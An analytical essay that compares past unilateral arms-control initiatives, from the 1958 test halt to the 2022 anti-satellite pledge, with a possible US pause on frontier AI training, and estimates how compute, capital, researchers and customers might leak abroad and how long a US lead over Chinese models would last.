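Kennedy tried a narrower halt on 10 June 1963, when he said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union didn't either. The United States gave up little at first, because it had tested heavily the year before and could continue underground. Atmospheric tests were also much easier to detect than underground ones.

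Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 the best by any American president since Roosevelt. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and Khrushchev accepted a ban on all but underground explosions, a proposal he had rejected until late that spring. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment", and they look like an example of GRIT. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech, and within ten days the two sides had agreed on a hotline. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's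 papers, though, as a gift from someone in Michigan.

By autumn the exchange had stalled. West Germany objected to it, an election year was approaching, and the Soviets had begun to offer initiatives of their own. The United States had to match these or spoil the mood, and Etzioni thought its leaders feared losing control.

Compliance with the treaty was imperfect. In the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), declassified papers show that State Department officials pointed to Soviet "technical violations" and that a gentlemen's agreement spared both governments public criticism. France and China stayed outside the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers routinely tested underground and kept developing new warheads.

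### Germ weapons, 1969–72

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and limit its biological research to defence. The country had only a limited stock of these weapons. The president's science advisers described them as slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States kept its chemical and nuclear weapons.

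Nixon had other reasons to act. Scientists and foreign governments were attacking American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the CIA had warned that many less developed countries could acquire biological or chemical weapons. Washington seems to have held no talks with Moscow before the announcement, but afterwards it heavily publicized the destruction of its stocks, which began in July 1971. The Soviet health minister accepted its invitation to visit a converted facility.

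About nine months after Nixon's announcement, American diplomats noticed signs that the Soviet position was changing. The Soviet Union proposed a draft treaty in early 1971, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, nearly two and a half years after the announcement. The convention banned the weapons but did not set up a system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence.

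American openness apparently did little to reassure the Soviet military. Bidgood and Revill quote a later interview with Sergei Rogov, the head of a Russian research institute, who said the military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. The gesture helped to produce a treaty but did not secure Soviet compliance. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation, which limited what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating.

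### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. He promised not to resume them before the end of the year, and to hold off for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. It lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it after an American test in February 1987.

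The Americans had reasons to distrust the offer besides their memory of 1961. Many believed the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before stopping, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets "don't have any more to do". The United States was building a new generation of nuclear weapons, whereas Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to block Reagan's planned missile defences. A Soviet document from 1986 suggests these officials were at least partly right, since it discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons.

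Gorbachev's announcement made things worse. He wrote to Reagan privately only a day before he told the world, and the White House took this as a sign of propaganda. It then hurriedly invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, a counteroffer that Moscow dismissed as a distraction.

The counteroffer eventually produced results. In 1988 the two countries measured nuclear tests together, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties limiting tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject, and they cite historians who believe Gorbachev's persistence wore down Western distrust. That is a real benefit, but much of it came after the moratorium had ended.

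### Bush and Gorbachev, autumn 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would bring home its short-range nuclear weapons and dismantle most of them. More than 3,000 warheads would be dismantled and over 1,000 others stored. He also took bombers and some long-range missiles off alert and cancelled several weapons programmes. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calculates that the whole American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest cut in so short a time.

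Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but didn't make his cuts depend on them. According to Koch, only the proposals for talks and a formal agreement required Soviet participation. Gorbachev heard of the plan hours before the public did. Eight days later he replied with cuts that went further in some respects and were expected to affect 10,000 or more weapons.

The cuts saved both governments money. Bush faced a large deficit, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Bush also worried that Moscow was losing control of its nuclear weapons, because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking apart. He valued getting Soviet warheads into central storage more than keeping American artillery shells in Europe.

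Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were politically but not legally binding, and that outsiders could not verify them. Satellites could detect some withdrawals, but neither side had a right to count the other's dismantled warheads. The reductions in short-range weapons were never written into a treaty.

### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth's surface, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) reported. These tests scatter debris that can endanger other satellites for decades. A Chinese test in 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and most were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Debris on that scale also makes it hard for a country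 to hide a test that breaks its promise.

The U.S. pledge not to destroy its own satellites in missile tests had no conditions and gave up little. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* pointed out that the United States could still test anti-satellite missiles without destroying anything, and could apparently still attack one satellite with another. The Department of Defense strongly supported the pledge.

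Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the pledge a step in the right direction but objected that the United States had already completed its tests. In remarks that appeared in EurAsian Times' *Stop The Hypocritical Practice*, he also asked about Russia's proposals, including a moratorium on medium-range missiles. Reagan had made much the same complaint about completed tests in 1985.

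Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests* reports that by October 2023, 37 states had pledged not to conduct destructive tests of these missiles, and 155 had voted for a United Nations resolution supporting the pledge. It also reports that only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy a satellite with one, so most of the states that pledged had no such tests to give up. Bidgood and Revill's 2026 study still found no reciprocity from the major space powers.

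An earlier promise about anti-satellite weapons was more successful. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said his country would not be the first to put such weapons in space, and Gorbachev later continued a halt to testing them. The Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985. But from 1986 Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union kept its halt, and it maintained some form of restriction until 1995. A rival's legislature can therefore respond with restraint even when its leader refuses, although this is hard to imagine in China.

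| Initiative | What the initiator gave up | Condition | Could outsiders check? | Rival's reply | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | New warhead tests | Others must stop too | Mostly, except for small underground tests | Joint halt after about seven months | Open Soviet resumption in 1961 |
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | Atmospheric tests, with underground tests still allowed | No Soviet atmospheric tests | Yes | Pause, then a treaty within eight weeks | Technical breaches |
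| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | A limited arsenal of doubtful value | None | Partly, through public destruction and a visit | Treaty after nearly two and a half years | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | About 19 months of tests | None at first, though extensions depended partly on the US | Mostly | No American halt, but later talks on verification | None known |
| Bush's nuclear cuts, 1991 | Thousands of short-range warheads | None for the main cuts | Some withdrawals, but not dismantling | Matching cuts after eight days | Outsiders could not verify compliance |
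| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive missile tests, after the US had done its own | None | Yes, from debris | No matching pledge from Russia, China or India | None known |

### Spare weapons or a margin of safety?

The states that moved first mostly gave up weapons and tests they could spare. Nixon renounced weapons his advisers considered nearly useless, and Bush cut weapons that had become a burden. The anti-satellite pledge ruled out tests of low military value, a judgment the Federation of American Scientists states in the title of *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The nuclear test halts were a greater sacrifice because they delayed new weapons, but neither side lost its ability to retaliate.

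Gorbachev's troop cuts are the clearest example of a state giving up a real margin of safety. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without demanding anything in return. The withdrawals went further than any proposal NATO had made in 14 years of talks. America's top military officer said they would in practice remove the threat of a surprise attack on Western Europe.

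Bunn and Holloway think these cuts did more in the long run than any other initiative they studied. NATO agreed to negotiate about aircraft, gave up a planned nuclear missile and softened its strategy. But it would not consider cutting naval forces, where it was furthest ahead, and Soviet generals complained that Gorbachev had sacrificed their country's security. Within a year the Berlin Wall was open, and many of his conservative critics later supported the coup against him. The troop cuts were only one cause of these events, but a Soviet hardliner could reasonably have called them a gift to the rival. They also did much to end the Cold War, which mattered more to Gorbachev than keeping the tanks.

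The stage of weapons development also seems to matter. Bidgood and Revill conclude that unilateral initiatives may be more viable once development or production has levelled off. Both superpowers had completed major modernisation programmes by 1991. In 1985 only the Soviet Union was close to that point, so a mutual halt would have held the United States back more. Bidgood and Revill advise states to act when their rivals are at a similar stage, but they draw this lesson from only three cases and warn against generalising from them.

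### Did the gesture produce the reply?

The two fastest replies came from governments that already had strong reasons to agree. Bush's 1991 plan took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). The Soviet Union was also short of money and had already begun to withdraw short-range weapons from its outlying republics.

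In 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both governments. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and wanted to isolate it, and he feared that West Germany might get nuclear weapons. He and Kennedy had also exchanged secret messages before Kennedy's speech. Reagan, by contrast, didn't want a test ban, and the Soviet Union failed to get one even after halting its own tests for 19 months.

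The gestures may still have helped. The United States had proposed a ban on all but underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962 without success, so the interests that made a deal attractive in 1963 were not enough by themselves. Kennedy's speech seems to have helped two governments act on a shared interest at the same time. But none of the six cases clearly shows a gesture turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

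The record also appears to contradict Lindskold and Finch, who found that players responded better to an unconditional promise than to a conditional one. This may be partly because Bunn and Holloway count two different things as conditional reciprocity. In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop testing if the others stopped. In 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States had stopped atmospheric tests and would not resume them as long as the Soviets also refrained, which is a unilateral moratorium with a condition attached. The success of conditional measures is therefore not an argument against going first.

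Private talks make the comparison even harder. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional measure of the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who has already heard an encouraging answer is more likely to act and more likely to succeed, so the talks may explain some of the success attributed to the public gesture. Research they cite also finds that officials who need quick results rarely take a first step when the rival's response is uncertain.

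### The cases people remember

Bunn and Holloway's main list has nine Soviet and American initiatives, and they report that eight received some cooperative response. The exception is Khrushchev's reduction of the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration dismissed it as propaganda and said economic conditions had forced him to make it. Khrushchev dropped his latest cuts in 1961, after Kennedy sought more money for missiles and called up reserves.

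The list leaves out two failures from the 1970s that Bunn and Holloway mention elsewhere, and they don't discuss the Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87. Adding these three would reduce the success rate from eight in nine to eight in twelve. Other initiatives probably failed so quietly that historians never studied them. Rose compared six American initiatives, both successes and failures, which is a better way to find out what makes such initiatives work.

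One failure from the 1970s concerned the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. President Carter wanted to cancel it in return for Soviet restraint in another area, since the Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to cancel. The Soviets offered a mutual renunciation of neutron bombs, which the United States rejected as inadequate. The United States then didn't deploy the bomb in Germany as planned, and got nothing in return.

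In 2019, Russia promised not to deploy certain medium-range missiles until American ones appeared in the same regions. For nearly three years, the United States, which had accused Russia of violating the treaty that banned such missiles, showed no interest in discussing the offer. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025.

Successful restraint can also go unnoticed. The superpowers refrained from attacking each other's reconnaissance satellites, and India and Pakistan have each kept a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests since 1998, through several crises. Such cases produce few speeches or signing ceremonies, so the record may leave out some successes as well.

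Soviet documents are scarce, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out, so historians can't easily settle how often restraint works. The same article warns that states often use arms control negotiations to gain a competitive advantage. Sceptics go much further. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century in which illusions about arms control damaged American policy. The secret Soviet germ programme is strong evidence for the sceptics' view. The treaties that followed Kennedy's speech and Gorbachev's troop cuts are hard to reconcile with it, though they also show how much depended on what the rival wanted.

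### How far does the analogy reach?

A halt to frontier AI training most resembles a nuclear test moratorium. The state keeps what it has, stops trying to improve it, and can start again whenever it chooses. Both governments may also fear training itself, as they feared fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s. A country outside the arrangement could give one of the parties a reason or an excuse to leave, as the French tests of 1960 did.

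The stage of development is much less favourable than in 1991. In 2026 AI was advancing faster than ever, and the United States was ahead of China. A US proposal for a freeze would have to ask China either to stop short of models the United States already has or to give up something China can't yet build. Reagan and Ryabkov both resented an offer from a state that seemed to have finished its own tests, and Chinese officials could likewise object to a freeze proposed by the country that trains the world's strongest models. If China promised only not to surpass those models, the United States would face the same difficulty Carter had with the neutron bomb.

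Nuclear arsenals also reach a point where more testing adds little security. A country with thousands of warheads could fall behind in testing for three years and still deter an attack. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons during an AI pause, so a modest Chinese lead would not necessarily leave it helpless. This is less reassuring to people who expect AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, since that might include a way to disable those weapons.

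A state that pauses AI development may also have less time to wait for a reply. In four of the six cases the rival responded in kind, after eight days, eight weeks, about seven months and nearly two and a half years. In the other two it never did. The Soviet Union could sustain its test moratorium for 19 months without an American halt because its existing weapons still protected it. If the American lead in AI is only months, a rival would have to answer a pause about as quickly as the Soviet Union answered Kennedy and Bush, and the Soviet Union was already close to agreement both times.

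A training run leaves no trace comparable to the tremor from a large nuclear explosion or the debris from a shattered satellite. AI researchers can also move more easily. Soviet weapons scientists couldn't leave for an American laboratory when Gorbachev stopped their tests, but American AI researchers work for private companies, and many could take a job in another country.

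## What would move abroad if one country paused?

An American pause might cut the world's frontier training by less than it cut America's, because researchers, chips, money and customers can move to other countries. Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades, since a country that taxes carbon may drive its steelworks to a country that doesn't. They call it leakage, meaning that a restriction in one jurisdiction causes the restricted activity to reappear in another.

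The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), by the United Nations panel on climate science, measures carbon leakage by dividing the rise in emissions abroad by the cut at home. The same formula works for AI training:

leakage rate = increase in training abroad caused by the restriction ÷ cut in training at home

If a country cuts 100 units of training compute and 30 units reappear abroad, the leakage rate is 30% and the world total falls by 70 units. At a rate of 100%, the restriction changes only where training happens, and above 100% it increases the world total.

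Leakage can happen even if no one moves abroad. When some countries burn less fuel, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. A pause could affect the chip market in a similar way. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so if American labs ordered fewer chips, foreign labs might get theirs sooner. But American labs might not order fewer, since they also need chips to serve customers.

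### Why a low leakage rate can be bad news

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so economists can add up the tonnes. Adding up training compute can mislead, because ten foreign projects with three units each may be unable to build anything dangerous, while a single project with 30 units can. If the danger comes mainly from the world's most capable project, it matters how large that project is and who runs it, and the leakage rate doesn't measure either.

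In this invented example, a country cuts 100 units of training compute at home. The rival has the largest project abroad, which starts with 20 units.

| What happens abroad | Leakage rate | Largest project abroad afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new allied projects get 3 units each | 30% | 20 units, run by the rival |
| One new allied project gets 30 units | 30% | 30 units, run by an ally |
| The rival's project gains 10 units because of the pause | 10% | 30 units, run by the rival |
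| The rival's project gains 15 units, as it would have done anyway | 0% | 35 units, run by the rival |

The outcome with no leakage is probably the worst for the country that paused. The rival grows in that outcome, but its growth doesn't count as leakage because the pause didn't cause it.

Relocation to an ally, relocation to the rival and the rival's own progress are separate problems, though arguments about a pause often treat them as one. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post that lists the questions the argument depends on, uses "China" as shorthand for any foreign state, including Canada. An American lab that moved to China would strengthen the rival directly, while one that moved its next training run to Canada would still be somewhere Washington has influence. One commenter on the post thought Canada would be fairly likely to follow American legislation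 if the case for it was reasonable and Washington made an effort.

Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" refers to Chinese labs continuing their own work. Rules against relocation wouldn't stop them, and how much that matters depends on how quickly they could catch up. Relocation to allies could still undermine the signal, since Beijing would be unlikely to believe in American restraint if American companies were training their next models in Toronto or Abu Dhabi.

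### Existing chips and data centres

The United States has most of the AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

A data centre can't move. Its owner could ship the chips abroad, but would need another building with enough power and cooling. Most owners would have little reason to do this, since they could keep using the chips in place to serve customers.

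Access to chips can move much faster. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, who studies AI chip policy, pointed out that people can use chips remotely, so a company can build a data centre in one country and work from another. He was worried about Chinese use of chips in places like Malaysia, but an American lab under a moratorium could also run its training in a foreign data centre without moving any employees. If there was spare capacity, this could take weeks rather than years.

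Congress could keep frontier training from moving abroad by applying the moratorium to American companies wherever they operate. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If none of them could train a frontier model or rent out chips to train one, a lab trying to escape the moratorium would have to find a large enough cluster in the remaining 29%. Some of that belongs to other American companies, and Chinese buyers hold a good part of the rest.

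Allied countries currently have little computing power to offer. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI clusters in operation.

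Export controls are the main obstacle to moving chips to China, but smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that through 2025 smugglers took into China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

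Still, 660,000 is only about 4% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that smuggling probably can't supply the millions of chips China would need to narrow the gap much. Legal sales could make more difference. In January 2026 the US government began judging licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. If Washington loosened export controls further during a pause, it could send compute directly to its rival.

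### New construction and capital

According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips will make up 30% of the total in a year, so where companies put new chips matters more than whether they move the old ones.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. OpenAI finished the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in an unusually fast 13 months. Even at that speed, a data centre begun abroad on the first day of a six-month pause would open well after the pause had ended. New construction would therefore help developers avoid a pause mainly if they expect it to last for years or to happen again. Sites already under construction, such as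 OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi, could take over sooner.

Small differences in expected profit can change where companies build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare ten countries using a financial model. In it, a year's delay lowers the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre, about $10 billion, by $543 million, while doubling its electricity price lowers it by $441 million. The delay alone moves the United States from second to fifth in the ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

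A moratorium wouldn't delay an American data centre in the same way, because the site could still open and serve customers, but it might reduce the site's revenue. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If a loss of revenue works the same way, a moratorium that cost American sites 5% of their revenue would harm them more than a year's delay. This is only a rough guide, because the model describes sites that are now too small for frontier training and the researchers call its conclusions tentative. But it suggests that developers might start to look abroad even if a moratorium cost them only a little.

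Companies that moved AI training abroad to avoid a pause would face obstacles there too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war with Iran would push the UAE from first place to sixth, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi. In Canada, Alberta has proposed keeping data centres 600 metres away from homes and limiting their use of farmland (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). Numerous jurisdictions around the world have already stopped data centre construction (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). If the United States paused, it could also refuse export licences for AI chips to any country that hosted the training it had banned, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips, though allies would resent this.

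Investors can redirect money within days, but they still need chips, power and buildings wherever they send it. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion of the nearly $1 trillion going into AI data centres worldwide in 2026. Few other countries could absorb much of the American share quickly.

If a pause frightened investors, much of their money might leave AI rather than move abroad. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A sell-off would hurt Americans without doing much for Chinese developers. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI, and the prospects there are more modest. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

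### Researchers

A researcher can resign and start work at another company within weeks. Moving abroad usually takes longer, because it requires a work permit and often a family willing to go. The new employer also needs enough compute to make the move worthwhile, which rules out most countries for now. But a foreign researcher in the United States whose visa depends on an employer may have to leave the country if they lose their job.

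Most researchers would still have safety, product or small-scale work to do during a moratorium. Those who care most about building the next frontier model would be the most likely to move abroad, but even they might wait out a six-month pause.

A lab that relocated would also have to take its models with it, and the US government has shown that it can control who uses them. In June 2026, it barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

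An order like that makes it harder to carry a model abroad, but it also gives foreign researchers a reason to leave. Chinese citizens working in American labs could move to China most easily, and a rule that stops them from using their employer's best models would make a job offer there more attractive. There seem to be no public figures on how many researchers left after the June order or how many would leave during a pause, so this is probably the weakest part of the evidence on leakage.

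### Customers

Customers can switch faster than anyone else. A business that uses a model over the internet can often change suppliers in days, unless it has built its software around one model's quirks. At the start of a moratorium, though, customers would have nothing better to switch to. They would start to leave when a foreign model outperformed the American ones or matched them at a lower price.

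China's open-weight models would be the obvious alternative. Anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, so customers don't have to send data to China. Government agencies and defence companies would probably be the slowest to switch, because their security rules often exclude Chinese suppliers.

Restrictions on access drive customers away sooner than restrictions on training do. Anthropic's suspension of its two models, for example, cut off customers everywhere at once. If American companies lost customers late in a long pause, they would have less money for training when the pause ended.

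### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is probably the best-documented case of computing moving abroad because of a national rule. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to earn new coins by adding entries to the currency's public ledger. China had about half of the world's mining capacity before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

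The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the Bitcoin network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes (billions of billions of calculations) per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it was back to 194, almost its level before China's ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. After about six months, the ban had little visible effect on the world total. These figures don't give an exact leakage rate, because mining would probably have grown without the ban and some Chinese miners had never stopped.

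The United States gained the most. Its share of world mining rose from 22% in June 2021 to 38% in January 2022, so China's ban helped make its main rival the leader. Kazakhstan's share reached 18% in August but fell to 13% by January, as its electricity supply began to fail and the government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. Russia was nearby and had plenty of energy, but its share fell from 11% to under 5% over the same five months, perhaps because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

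Mining also continued in China. The country's reported share fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks nobody could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. It suspects that many miners kept working through the summer and hid their locations, for instance with virtual private networks. Four years after the ban, China still had 14% of world mining, the third-largest share, according to figures from the mining company Luxor that Bitcoin News reported.

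Frontier training would be harder to move than Bitcoin mining. Mining machines work independently, so their owners can divide them among hundreds of small sites, while a large training run usually needs many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Bitcoin also pays out roughly the same number of coins however many miners take part, so when the Chinese machines shut down, the remaining miners earned more. An AI pause would benefit the remaining developers in a similar but weaker way, through cheaper chips and less competition for customers.

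Large AI sites are also easier to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are doing. A company could hide a forbidden training run in a data centre that openly served customers, which would conceal it better than most Chinese miners could conceal their work.

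### Stem cell research after 2001

Laboratory scientists may be a better guide to what AI researchers would do. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from their federally funded research.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 early studies of these cells. They compared these citations with those of 51 early studies of RNA interference, a new area of cell biology that the policy didn't cover. American output was 35–40% lower than expected without the policy. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, but by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

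The recovery came mainly from elite American universities, which could raise private money, and from Americans who worked with colleagues abroad. It began before much of the promised state funding had arrived.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers and found no significant loss for the United States over the decade as a whole. Its 34% share of embryonic stem cell papers was as large as its share in RNA interference. This is compatible with a steep early drop, because scientists published only 42 papers in the five years after the field's first major study in 1998, too few to affect the decade's total much. For AI, the early years are the important ones, because the United States could easily lose its lead if a pause cut its output by more than half for two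 years.

The policy also affected people who had never worked in the United States. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil with people in the field who saw American reluctance as an opportunity to distinguish themselves. If a foreign government starts a programme for that reason, the leakage rate should include it, even though nobody has relocated. Nearly 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors, who were much more likely to come from countries with permissive rules. American scientists could therefore join work abroad without emigrating, and AI researchers could do the same by video call unless the moratorium covered what they did for foreign labs.

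But Bush's policy limited only one source of money, whereas a moratorium would forbid the activity itself. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained, including Germany, France and Japan, are a closer match, because their laws or prevailing attitudes held the research back. Together they produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010 but only 11% of those on human embryonic ones, and they didn't recover as the United States did. Some of this may reflect a lack of interest among their scientists rather than the constraints. Even so, the American recovery is weak evidence of what would happen under a ban that also covered privately funded work.

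### What carbon prices suggest

Carbon leakage has mostly been modest. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates rates for individual manufacturing industries in many countries. The median is about 3%, but the average is 14% because a few rates are much higher, especially in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, calculates that trade offset about 13% of the emissions cuts from carbon prices at cement and steel plants.

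These low rates partly reflect cautious policies. Governments that feared losing their heavy industry often gave it exemptions or free permits, and the IPCC notes that leakage rises with the price of carbon. A ban on frontier training would be much stricter than most carbon prices. Steel and cement are also expensive to transport, which helps keep production near customers, whereas a company can sell access to an AI model anywhere.

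Estimates of carbon leakage from theoretical models vary far more than the measurements do. Two models reviewed by the IPCC put the rate at around 11%, but a 2005 model by Babiker gives anything from 25% to 130%. Babiker assumed that large producers have lower costs, that companies plan around their competitors' moves and that customers treat the products as interchangeable. These assumptions fit frontier AI fairly well, perhaps better than they fit steel, so the low rates for carbon are weak evidence that an AI moratorium would cause little leakage. The better reasons to expect limited leakage in the short run are the shortage of chips and power abroad and America's ability to apply the rule to its own companies wherever they operate.

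### What might not come back

Neither China's ban on Bitcoin mining nor the American limits on stem cell funding shows what returns when a restriction ends. China never lifted its ban, and American stem cell research recovered before President Obama removed the limits in 2009. Any estimate of what would return after an AI pause therefore has to be based on how long each kind of move lasts.

A data centre built abroad during a pause would probably stay in use for a decade or more. Its owners would have to replace the chips every three to six years. They could put the new ones in the United States, but they would still have a working site abroad with a power supply. Cancelled American projects would be slow to restart. In North America the average wait for a large transformer, which a site needs to connect to the grid, is more than two years. A six-month pause could therefore reduce American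 capacity for much longer if developers took it as a reason to stop building.

Individual researchers might return for better pay or more compute. A team that had left together and founded a company would be harder to bring back, and whatever its members had taught their new colleagues would stay abroad. Customers would probably return to American models if these were clearly better again, although some would keep a second supplier in case Washington intervened again. Investors would also allow for another pause when deciding where to build a data centre meant to last twelve years.

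## How long could the leader pause before a rival caught up?

Even if no American company or researcher moved abroad, Chinese labs would keep working during an American pause. How long the United States could pause before they caught up depends on two numbers that people often confuse. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how many months the leader could pause before the follower caught up. The two would be equal if the follower kept moving at its old speed. But a follower that had been learning from the leader might slow down as it ran out of things to copy, and so take longer to catch up.

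### How far behind are Chinese models?

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, which combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. That comparison differs slightly because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese labs keep their best models closed.

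In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two designed so that developers could not have trained on the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills and found a smaller gap. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the institute found DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

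Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that it outranked Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the comparison site Arena while costing 40% less. Within a week, British and American testers found that it trailed the best American models on cyber tasks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

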